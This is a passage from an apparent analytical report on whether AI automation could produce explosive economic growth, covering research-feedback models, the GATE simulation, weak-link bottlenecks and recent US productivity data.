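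To see why, suppose that an AI worker costs $15,000 to build, doesn't wear out, and produces $25,000 of output a year. If the economy reinvests a fifth of that output in building more AI workers, each one pays for a third of another every year. The AI workforce then grows by 33 percent a year, far faster than any human population ever has, and the economy grows at the same rate once AI does most of the work.

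### Research sectors that feed one another

The most developed model of the Boom Loop's later links is in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, April 2026). It treats the economy as a network of research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better AI software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can work on software, chip design or anything else. Better chips then help all of this research. Higher output also pays for more chips and research, which creates an economic loop.

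In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. By "explosive" they mean that the growth rate keeps rising, not that it reaches 30 percent, as in Davidson's earlier report. They explain that only three kinds of information are needed to determine whether growth will become explosive: labor's share of income, the returns to research in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector.

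Under one set of estimates, the long-run growth rate doubles when AI performs 8 percent of the tasks in every sector, and growth becomes explosive at 13 percent. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere, a singularity occurs within six years.

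### A case with two kinds of research

A simplified version of the model shows how loops that are too weak on their own can be explosive together. Let the amount of AI labor be

N = S · H · K,

where S is the efficiency of AI software, H is the computing power that a dollar buys, and K is the amount that the economy has invested in AI chips. Suppose that when AI does a share a of the tasks in a field, doubling N multiplies the field's research effort by 2^a. The technology then improves by r × a doublings.

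In this example, software has an r of 1 and 60 percent of its research tasks are automated, while chips have an r of 5 and 10 percent of their research tasks are automated. K stays fixed for now, and AI labor doubles once.

- With the software loop alone, one doubling of AI labor leads to 0.6 doublings of software efficiency, and therefore of AI labor. That leads to another 0.36, then 0.22, and so on. The total approaches 2.5 doublings and stops there.
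- With the chip loop alone, the rounds are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and the total approaches 2 doublings.
- With both loops, the first doubling leads to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 more. The next round gives 1.21, then 1.33, and the total has no limit.

The economic loop adds a third term. If AI does a share a of the tasks in ordinary production, a doubling of AI labor eventually raises output by a doublings, once other capital has grown to match. If the economy spends a constant share of its output on AI chips, K rises by the same proportion. Growth is then explosive if

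r(software) × a(software) + r(chips) × a(chips) + a(production) > 1.

The table applies this test to estimates of r from earlier sections. Tadepalli's estimate for software is 1.07, and Bloom and colleagues' figures imply 5 for chips and 0.3 for the whole economy. The table uses 0.45 instead of 0.3 because better technology in general also leads to more capital.

| Loop | Strength if AI does every task | AI does 13.3% of tasks everywhere | AI does all software research and 5% elsewhere |
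|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1.07 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Chip research | 5 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Production | 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Total | 7.5 | 1.00 | 1.39 |

The threshold in the simplified version is 13.3 percent, almost exactly the published figure. The match is partly luck, because the simplified version counts a task in chip research five times as much as one in production, while Davidson and colleagues find a ratio of about ten.

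The simplified version also shows why growth rises so steeply near the threshold. If the human workforce grows at the same steady rate in every field, automating a share a of all tasks multiplies long-run growth by (1 − a)/(1 − 7.5a). Growth is 1.4 times as high when 4 percent of tasks are automated, 2.3 times at 8 percent and about 9 times at 12 percent. A Boom Loop that doubled trend growth would therefore require more than half of the automation that would make growth explosive, and growth would be much higher but steady only within a narrow range of automation.

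In the last column, the loops outside software research add 0.32. An r of 0.68 in software research is therefore enough to set off explosive growth, compared with 1 when the number of chips is fixed. This matters for the previous section's dispute about experiments. If experiments have the same weight as in Greenblatt's formula, 5 percent automation elsewhere lowers the required r from 1.8 to just under 1, because the growing economy supplies more and better chips.

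### Six years to a singularity

How long an explosion takes depends heavily on chips. Suppose r is 1.07, λ is 1, and software efficiency is growing 2.5-fold a year when AI takes over all software research. With a fixed number of chips, efficiency would reach infinity after about 17 years. If the total supply of computing power also grew by 35 percent a year, as chip density did between 1971 and 2014, it would take six years. That agrees with the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, again partly by luck. The shorter time requires chips to keep improving as they did when people designed them, but it doesn't require AI to do any chip research.

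Most of the economy would change little for much of that time. If AI does only 5 percent of the tasks in ordinary production, a thousandfold increase in AI labor directly raises output by 1,000^0.05, or about 41 percent. Doubling output takes a millionfold increase. The singularity would therefore happen in software first, and output would follow only once AI labor had become extremely abundant, unless AI took over many more tasks along the way. Four years into the six, GDP growth might look no more unusual than it does in a good decade.

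The assumption that matters most is how tasks combine. Davidson and colleagues use the Cobb-Douglas form, in which a given percentage increase in AI labor always raises total effort by the same percentage, however little human labor there is. If AI does 13.3 percent of the tasks and its labor increases a millionfold, total effort rises about sixfold. But with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, the same increase raises total effort by only 15 percent, because the other 86.7 percent of the tasks limit it. Davidson and colleagues say such bottlenecks are important, but argue that growth could still explode if AI took over new tasks fast enough. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach much less explosive results in a model built around these bottlenecks.

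The estimate for chips matters almost as much. It accounts for two thirds of the total when automation is equal. If r for chips were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 13 to 28 percent. The estimate of 5 comes from four decades in which engineers could keep shrinking transistors. A chip factory also takes years to build, even when the design is ready.

Growth may also depend on whether a huge number of AI researchers can work at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. In standard growth models, enough researchers can achieve any rate of progress. Trammell adds a limit on how many can usefully work in parallel. Better tools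 for dividing and coordinating the work can raise this limit. If it rises as fast as the number of researchers, it makes no difference to growth. If it rises more slowly but still faster than the technology improves, growth still explodes, but later. If it only keeps up with ordinary exponential progress, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

Nobody has measured how fast this limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing at what team size extra agents stop helping. The six-year result is especially vulnerable to this limit because it requires research effort to grow without bound in the last months.

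Tadepalli also objects to simply counting AI researchers. If more researchers could always make up for less ability, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. AI systems can become more able as well as more numerous, so his objection weakens the usual models more than the case for the loop itself. Cunningham and colleagues say the condition for acceleration with economic feedback still has to be measured, so the numbers in any such model are provisional. Davidson and colleagues describe their result as "a statement about possibility".

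### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE*, a simulation that Epoch AI released in 2025, produces high growth even though its tasks are hard to substitute for one another. It has three connected parts. The first turns investment in chips and research into computing power and better software. The second converts these into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The third calculates output, part of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner who knows the future chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

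Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20 percent a year in this model once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The results surprised them because they had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back more.

A rough calculation helps explain the results. *GATE*'s default setting implies an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. If AI does 30 percent of the tasks at almost no cost and all the workers it replaces move to the other 70 percent, effective labor rises at most 2.5-fold. If those workers stopped working instead, the limit would be 1.7-fold. These gains are limited and one-off, but an economy that achieved the 2.5-fold gain in five years would grow by about 20 percent a year over that period, assuming that other capital kept up.

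In *GATE*, growth at 30 percent automation would fade if AI stopped taking over new tasks, unlike the explosion in the innovation-network model, where growth leads to more growth. The speed of automation therefore matters even more than its extent. The same 2.5-fold gain spread over 30 years would add only about 3 percentage points a year to growth, though even that would be well above anything the United States has sustained.

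Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's dates. Its default run has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. They tried three changes to make its forecasts more conservative: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors don't know how much automation is possible, and workers who lose their jobs to AI don't move to other tasks. With all three changes, the model still predicts growth of 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation, and growth becomes explosive around when AI can do every task.

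The *GATE* model also leaves out productivity growth that doesn't come from AI research, so it captures little of the third link of the Boom Loop, in which AI speeds up innovation in medicine, energy or manufacturing. Growth in the model comes mainly from adding digital workers. If that is right, the economy could grow faster than its 2 percent trend even with few new ideas from AI outside its own field. Any such ideas would raise growth further, so leaving them out biases *GATE*'s growth projections downward.

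The model is probably too optimistic in other respects. It doesn't treat physical work separately, though such work needs robots as well as software, and its planner faces no regulators or monopolies. The planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and far more than the world actually spent. Allowing for uncertainty and for the value that developers can't capture reduces this only to about 15 percent of output. Potlogea and Ho think the gap is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may see obstacles that the model misses. Because this investment pays for the digital workers, an error in its size would also affect the model's growth rates.

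## Bottlenecks that could hold growth down

Many economists who expect moderate growth accept that AI will become extremely capable but doubt that the rest of the economy can keep up. Output depends on many kinds of work at once, so if AI transforms some while others barely improve, the slow ones hold down the total. This is a strong argument against growth of 10 percent or more in the next few years, but a much weaker one against growth of 4 percent.

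### Weak links and the Baumol effect

If a hospital could diagnose every patient instantly and for free, it would treat more people, but only until it ran out of nurses and beds. Nursing would then be a weak link, a task that improves slowly, is hard to replace, and so limits what the whole hospital can do.

How tight the limit is depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and on s, the share of the economy's spending that goes to the tasks AI improves. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what happens if those tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else changes:

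new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. Making half of the economy infinitely productive would no more than double output. This is Amdahl's law with shares of spending in place of shares of working time.

| Share of the economy made infinitely productive | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
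|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| 50% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

The same example produces the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. Suppose an economy has two halves and a σ of 0.5, and only the first half improves. Once that half is ten times as productive, total output is 1.8 times as high, but the half's share of spending has fallen from 50 percent to 9 percent. The economy's growth rate is the average of the two halves' growth rates, weighted by spending. If the first half improves by 10 percent a year, the economy therefore grows by 5 percent a year at first, but after 24 years it grows by less than 1 percent a year.

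*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* gives farming as an example of an industry whose share of GDP fell as it became more productive. A reviewer of Davidson's 2021 report, quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*, described the extreme case, in which productivity doubles every year for one product but never rises for another, and growth eventually falls to zero.

The formula understates the gain in one respect, because it assumes that no workers change jobs. If AI takes over cognitive work, σ is 0.3, and the people who did that work (half of the workforce) move to the remaining jobs and do them equally well, the gain is about 48 percent instead of 19. Few accountants could immediately become good electricians, so the actual gain is probably between those two figures.

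Spread over ten years, even the 19 percent gain would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, almost doubling the trend. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* makes a similar calculation with less severe weak links and gets about 3.5 points. Growth could therefore rise a lot for a time despite weak links, but it can stay high only if AI keeps taking over new tasks.

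Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. Studies of how easily capital as a whole replaces labor mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and the value for individual tasks should be lower, because firms can also change which tasks they give to machines. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. A low σ would produce such a fall. But the share rose in the late 1990s, when computing was already getting cheaper, so new uses can outweigh falling prices for some years.

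### How much of past growth came from automation

In Jones and Tonetti's account, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. To measure how much this contributed to growth, they needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over, which no official statistic records.

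In what they call a "heroic measurement", they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list, for each industry, a hundred or more tasks that had been essential for decades and that people could in principle perform. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at roughly ten-year intervals. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

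The next step is to separate the effect of automation from other improvements. Labor productivity, adjusted for labor's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. When machines take over a task, workers can concentrate on the ones that are left, and with a σ of 0.3 this accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points. That leaves roughly −0.1 percent for everything else, including people getting better at their tasks. Total factor productivity nevertheless grew by 1.2 percent a year. Capital earned 35 percent of income, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people:

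−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2.

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that machines had improved just as fast since 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. In that case, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. The machines would have made the same few tasks ever cheaper, and spending would have moved elsewhere.

The 87 percent figure is uncertain. When the two economists presented the work in February 2026, they put it at "around half", according to the summary in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). If σ is 0.5, stopping automation would have eliminated 134 percent of the growth, so productivity would have fallen. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' lead over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Automation plausibly mattered a great deal, but these data can't establish how much.

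### Two simulated futures

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a loop much like the Boom Loop. Part of output pays for research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises. They assume that ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated. They also assume that people improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose "via introspection". The two main versions of the model differ in how fast machines improve.

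| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the slower version, whether the last 3 percent of tasks are ever automated makes almost no difference for the next 75 years, but in the faster version, growth never explodes if some tasks always require humans. The faster version also starts with the economy growing at 4.2 percent, faster than the US economy was growing, so its dates are probably too early even if machines improve that quickly.

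The slower version is still close to an explosion. In its central case, growth eventually reaches about 19 percent a year, though only after more than a century. By Jones and Tonetti's own approximation, growth would have no ceiling if the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year started at 1.75 percent instead of 1.7. Nobody can measure automation that precisely, but the model does support the conclusion that growth would accelerate slowly at the historical pace of automation.

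These results have irritated people on both sides. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) treats the paper as a good illustration of the divide and traces the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a later version, whose fastest case, "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes. In Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), a skeptic of explosive growth complains that the model produces explosive growth under some assumptions and business as usual under others, which gives neither side much reason to change its mind.

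Jones expects something between the extremes. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that large gains must wait until machines can do the vast majority of such remaining tasks. The version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* allows for growth above 5 percent a year if that happens. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) interprets the essay as a case for modest effects in the medium term.

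Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic since June 30, 2026, while on leave from Stanford. According to the note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of the essay, the company approached him only after he had finished the original.

### How fast machines would have to take over

Jones and Tonetti's accounting also gives a rough way to compare the two camps. If capital keeps its share of income, output per worker grows by about

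x/(1 − σ) − 0.1 percent a year,

where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and −0.1 is the historical contribution of everything else. With σ at 0.3:

| Pace of automation | x | Time to halve the remaining human tasks | Growth per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business since 1950 | 1.7% | 41 years | 2.3% |
| Computer industry, 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 17 years | 5.9% |
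| Pace needed for 10% growth | 7.1% | 10 years | 10% |
| A slower case from Windows on Theory | 9.5% | 7 years | 13.5% |

Even if bottlenecks strongly limit growth, growth of 10 percent requires automation to go about four times as fast as it has since 1950. This is the best reply to the economists' case, because a bottleneck task holds growth down only until machines can do it, and AI may be able to learn the remaining tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

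Windows on Theory considers a case in which the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months. In a given industry, half as many tasks take at least two hours as take at least one, a quarter as many take at least four, and so on. Each doubling would then halve the share of tasks that people still have to do, so the industry would go from 50 percent automation to 97 percent in two years.

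The blog calls this very aggressive because it ignores the time firms need to adopt AI. The doubling times also come mainly from software tasks, and nobody has shown that nursing or plumbing follows the same pattern. The blog therefore includes the slower case, in which machines take over about 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year (9.5 percent as a continuous rate). Using Benjamin Jones's model of research, the blog finds that a pace like this could still raise productivity tenfold within one to two decades.

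The network model of research sectors also still predicts explosive growth if automation is fast enough, so we can't tell whether weak links would prevent it without estimating the pace of automation. The historical estimate of that pace is a reasonable starting point for physical work, where progress still depends on building machines. It is a poor guide to computer work, where companies can copy an AI system as soon as it can do a task. Even there, slow adoption by firms could keep automation well below the pace the technology allows.

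### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They are "extremely bullish on AI" and believe an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. They are answering people such as Dario Amodei, who has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year.

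Doubling people's incomes in 15 years would require growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Making them ten times as rich would require 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make them a hundred times as rich as today. Growth can't reach these rates immediately, so the later years would have to be faster still. For example, if growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling income by year 15 would require 6.1 percent a year for the other ten.

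This is a good check on careless forecasts, but it relies on intuition about what seems like a lot. Few people in 1870 would have predicted a twentyfold rise in income over the next 150 years. Windows on Theory mentions that Japan's economy at least doubled every decade during its postwar boom, which requires growth of about 7 percent a year. Japan could copy technology that already existed elsewhere, but AI would have to create a similar backlog of better methods for everybody to adopt.

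Moll and Imas then concede that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth, and that even a textbook model can produce an explosion once machines replace workers. But they argue that such a model depends on five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
3. Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
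4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology therefore improves explosively.

The first is again the pace of automation, and the threshold for double-digit growth may be lower than it sounds. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's economic scenarios (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*) in their favor, because only the extreme one reaches double digits. In that scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year when AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and robots don't have to take over most physical work. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030. Charles Jones co-wrote both these scenarios and the weak-link model, and the results differ so much mainly because they describe such different speeds of automation.

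The second assumption is the Baumol effect, in which spending moves away from what AI makes cheap. Moll and Imas list several reasons this could happen: some jobs are too messy to automate, some inputs are scarce, and people want a human to provide certain services. A patient may want a human therapist even when software gives equally good advice. If such services come to dominate spending, cheap software will add little to growth.

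One reply is that as automated goods get cheaper, people may spend the savings on new goods. When food became cheap, families bought cars and telephones, which factories could make more and more efficiently. If AI invents products that machines can make, the automated part of the economy could keep its share of spending.

New goods can push GDP growth either way, however. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) argues that little can be concluded from economic theory alone about how fast GDP would grow, even if machines did everything. Trammell explains elsewhere that statisticians calculate real growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by spending. Suppose old goods grow by 2 percent a year and new ones by 50 percent. If people spend a tenth of their money on the new goods, real growth is 6.8 percent, and if they spend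 half, it is 26 percent. But a product adds almost nothing to measured growth when it first appears, because there is no earlier quantity to compare it with. A society that kept inventing valuable products and moving on to the next could therefore become far better off without a matching rise in GDP. Moll and Imas likewise expect GDP to miss some of AI's benefits.

The third assumption may fail if workers lose wages faster than others increase their spending. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labor's share of income drops by 15 percentage points, to 45 percent, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers have no job, yet output grows by 15 percent a year. Falling wages need not stop growth as long as the owners of machines spend or reinvest what they earn, but they do make voters more likely to want to slow things down.

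Cyberattacks, the fourth item, are a real danger in an economy with weak links. Jones points out that damage to one link can be very costly, for example if somebody used AI to hack the financial system. But a single attack that destroyed 5 percent of a year's output would reduce growth only once. Keeping growth below 10 percent for many years would take repeated attacks, or enough fear of them that companies limited their use of AI.

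The fifth assumption is probably unnecessary. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of 30 percent growth did not depend on new ideas, and *GATE* gets most of its growth from adding digital workers. Windows on Theory calculates that 50 million additional workers would raise US output by about 18 percent, and that doubling the workforce would raise it by about half. Moll and Imas object that new human workers can take nearly any job, while AI systems can so far do only some of them. This objection concerns the first two assumptions, which matter most.

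Moll has bet on a related prediction. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he will pay $40,000 to a charity if, in any quarter through 2033, US output per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Otherwise, the philosopher William MacAskill will pay him $10,000. A rebound from a recession wouldn't count, because growth is measured from the previous peak. Two other people have bet against Andrew Ho at the same odds, which imply a 20 percent chance of such growth. The bet doesn't test all of Moll and Imas's claim, since Moll would win if growth were 12 percent, even though that would prove the essay wrong.

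Moll and Imas argue against an explosion in growth and reject a rate of 10 percent, but their baseline is 4 to 5 percent. If the population grows by half a percent a year, that baseline means about 4 percent growth per person, or twice the trend. By the accounting above, automation would have to proceed almost twice as fast as it has since 1950. Their baseline would therefore count as a success for the Boom Loop.

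### Mathematics and drug development

Bottlenecks are much tighter in some fields of research than in others. In 2026, AI systems solved a series of famous open problems in mathematics. Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, as their evidence for the explosion in capabilities. Mathematicians need ideas and a way to check them. AI can supply the ideas, and a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for anything in the outside world.

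A new drug also starts with an idea, but someone then has to make the compound, test it for safety, give it to patients and wait to see whether they get better. A cancer trial that measures survival over five years takes at least five years, however well it is designed. If a drug took three years in the laboratory and seven in trials, and AI cut the laboratory time to nothing, drugs would arrive 1.4 times as fast.

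AI cannot replace every trial, but it could still make them more productive by choosing better candidates. If AI raised the share of drugs that succeed from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs. It might also find early signs that predict whether a treatment will work, which would allow shorter trials, but regulators would first need evidence that those signs are reliable.

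EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports research by Imas and co-authors in which scientific output would double in some fields and rise 15-fold in computer science and statistics if AI took on the nonphysical work. Under Amdahl's law, these gains would follow if physical work made up half of the research in the fields where output doubled and about 7 percent in computer science and statistics.

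The slower fields matter more for economic growth than the mathematics results might suggest. Few people buy proofs, so a mathematical discovery raises output only if it improves something people buy, such as software, chips or medicines. Some of these improvements will need only new code, but when one needs a factory or a clinical trial, a faster proof will do little to bring the benefits sooner.

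### Electricity, permits and local votes

AI also faces physical limits, because each additional digital worker needs chips and electricity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that investment in data centers has climbed sharply and that prices have risen for direct inputs such as memory chips. Higher prices don't prove that the limit will last, since they encourage suppliers to expand. But chip factories and power lines take years to build, which is a long time if the forecast is for explosive growth by the early 2030s.

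Permits are a different kind of bottleneck because better technology doesn't shorten public hearings. Governments can speed up approval, and the promise of rapid growth would give them a reason to, but many voters want the opposite. In November 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Companies can build in towns with less opposition or in other countries, so votes like these are more likely to delay new computing power and raise its cost than to cap the supply.

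## What the productivity figures show so far

Output per hour in the United States has grown faster since 2023 than it did in the 2010s. But over the latest year it grew by 2.1 percent, the same as its average since 1947. The fourth link of the Boom Loop, faster growth in output per person, is therefore not yet visible in the official data. Economists disagree about whether and how much AI has contributed to the improvement since 2023.

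### The latest official figures

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) estimates that GDP grew at an annualized rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, up from 2.2 percent in the second. An annualized rate is how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so growth over the three months was a little over 1 percent. The first estimate of the third-quarter annualized rate was 3.4 percent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment, including software and the construction of AI data centers.

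Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, also grew strongly in the third quarter of 2026, at an annualized 3.6 percent according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), though by only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. Growth over longer periods has been much more ordinary. The figures in the table are for businesses outside farming. The latest year's figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and the other historical figures come from its *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in September.

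| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, annualized | 3.6% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity growth since late 2019 has been 0.6 percentage points faster than in the previous business cycle, which began just before the financial crisis, but no faster than the postwar average.

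GDP per person has not left its trend either. GDP grew by roughly 2.2 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. If the population grew by half a percent, GDP per person rose by about 1.7 percent, slightly less than usual, even with a strong third quarter.

### What output per hour measures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures labor productivity by dividing an index of inflation-adjusted output by an index of hours worked. Productivity growth is therefore roughly output growth minus growth in hours. In 2025, output grew by 2.5 percent and hours by 0.4 percent, so productivity grew by about 2.1 percent.

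The measure leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households, and the businesses it covers produce about 76 percent of GDP. Their productivity growth would need to rise by about 1.3 percentage points (1/0.76) to add one point to the growth of the whole economy on its own. Output per person also depends on how many hours people work.

A rise in output per hour doesn't show what caused it. The bureau lists technology, capital investment, the use of existing capacity, management and workforce skills among the possible influences. A company that buys faster machines raises its labor productivity even if nobody has had a new idea. Total factor productivity, which subtracts the contribution of capital, is more relevant to the third link of the Boom Loop but harder to estimate.

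Statisticians also keep revising both halves of the ratio. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) typically updates about five years of GDP figures every fall, as more complete data arrive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 while leaving output unchanged, which automatically raised productivity. Some of the changes have been as large as the effects that economists are looking for:

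| Figure | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, year to third quarter of 2025 | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Productivity, fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| GDP, fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| GDP, second quarter of 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| GDP, third quarter of 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The earlier productivity figures appear in Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* and in a summary for traders by the exchange operator CME Group. Revisions go in both directions, so nobody can correct for them in advance. In August, the Bureau of Economic Analysis still put second-quarter GDP growth at 1.5 percent. The latest productivity growth figure, 3.6 percent, also predates the upward revision of GDP. If all the extra output came from nonfarm businesses and hours stayed the same, that figure would rise to about 4.8 percent, and productivity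 growth over the year would rise from 2.1 to about 2.4 percent.

### The dispute of February 2026

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, said in the Financial Times in February that the productivity take-off from AI was finally visible. He estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He thought the economy was moving from a phase of investment in AI to a "harvest phase", but said it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a new trend.

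Brynjolfsson's immediate evidence was a revision of the employment figures. The government had cut its estimate of the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to be growing strongly. The difference of 403,000 jobs is only about a quarter of a percent of the roughly 159 million on American payrolls, so the revision added roughly a quarter of a point to productivity growth. Most of his 2.7 percent had to come from growth in output.

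When Brynjolfsson wrote his article, forecasters expected fourth-quarter growth of 3.7 percent, but the first official estimate was 1.4 percent, and it was soon cut to 0.7. Fox Business' *US economic growth revised lower in fourth quarter* gives −0.6, 3.8 and 4.4 percent for the first three quarters. With 3.7 percent for the fourth, GDP would have grown by 2.8 percent over the year. Subtracting job growth of 0.1 percent leaves productivity growth of 2.7 percent, which matches Brynjolfsson's number, though he may have used another method. With 0.7 percent for the fourth quarter, the same calculation gives 1.9 percent.

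The official productivity series fits his estimate better because it excludes the government. By September it showed growth of 2.5 percent between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, not far from his figure. But growth over the previous year was 2.3 percent, and comparing whole years, growth slowed from 3.0 percent in 2024 to 2.1 percent in 2025. Productivity grew well in 2025, but the improvement had begun at least a year earlier, when AI tools were weaker and fewer firms used them, which makes AI a less likely explanation.

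Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, drew the opposite conclusion about the same economy. "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", he wrote, adapting Robert Solow's remark about computers in the 1980s. He saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, nor in the profit margins of large listed companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Profit margins are a weak test, because if all the firms in an industry use AI to cut their costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving their margins unchanged.

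Stephen Brown of Capital Economics looked for the effect in information and communication technology, where one would expect it to appear first. In the third quarter of 2025, output in these industries rose while employment fell. The early job cuts probably reversed excessive hiring during the pandemic, but firms had kept cutting while business boomed, and he concluded that AI was making a large contribution to productivity. This is better evidence than the national total because it concerns firms that certainly use AI. But these industries were also selling a lot of equipment and computing to AI companies. Such demand can raise output per employee whether or not staff use AI, for example when a cloud provider fills half-empty data centers.

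### Hoarded workers

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, offers an explanation for the recent rise in productivity growth that involves no new technology. Productivity growth rose from about 1.3 percent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 percent since 2022, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Output grew about as fast as before, but labor grew about 1.3 points a year more slowly.

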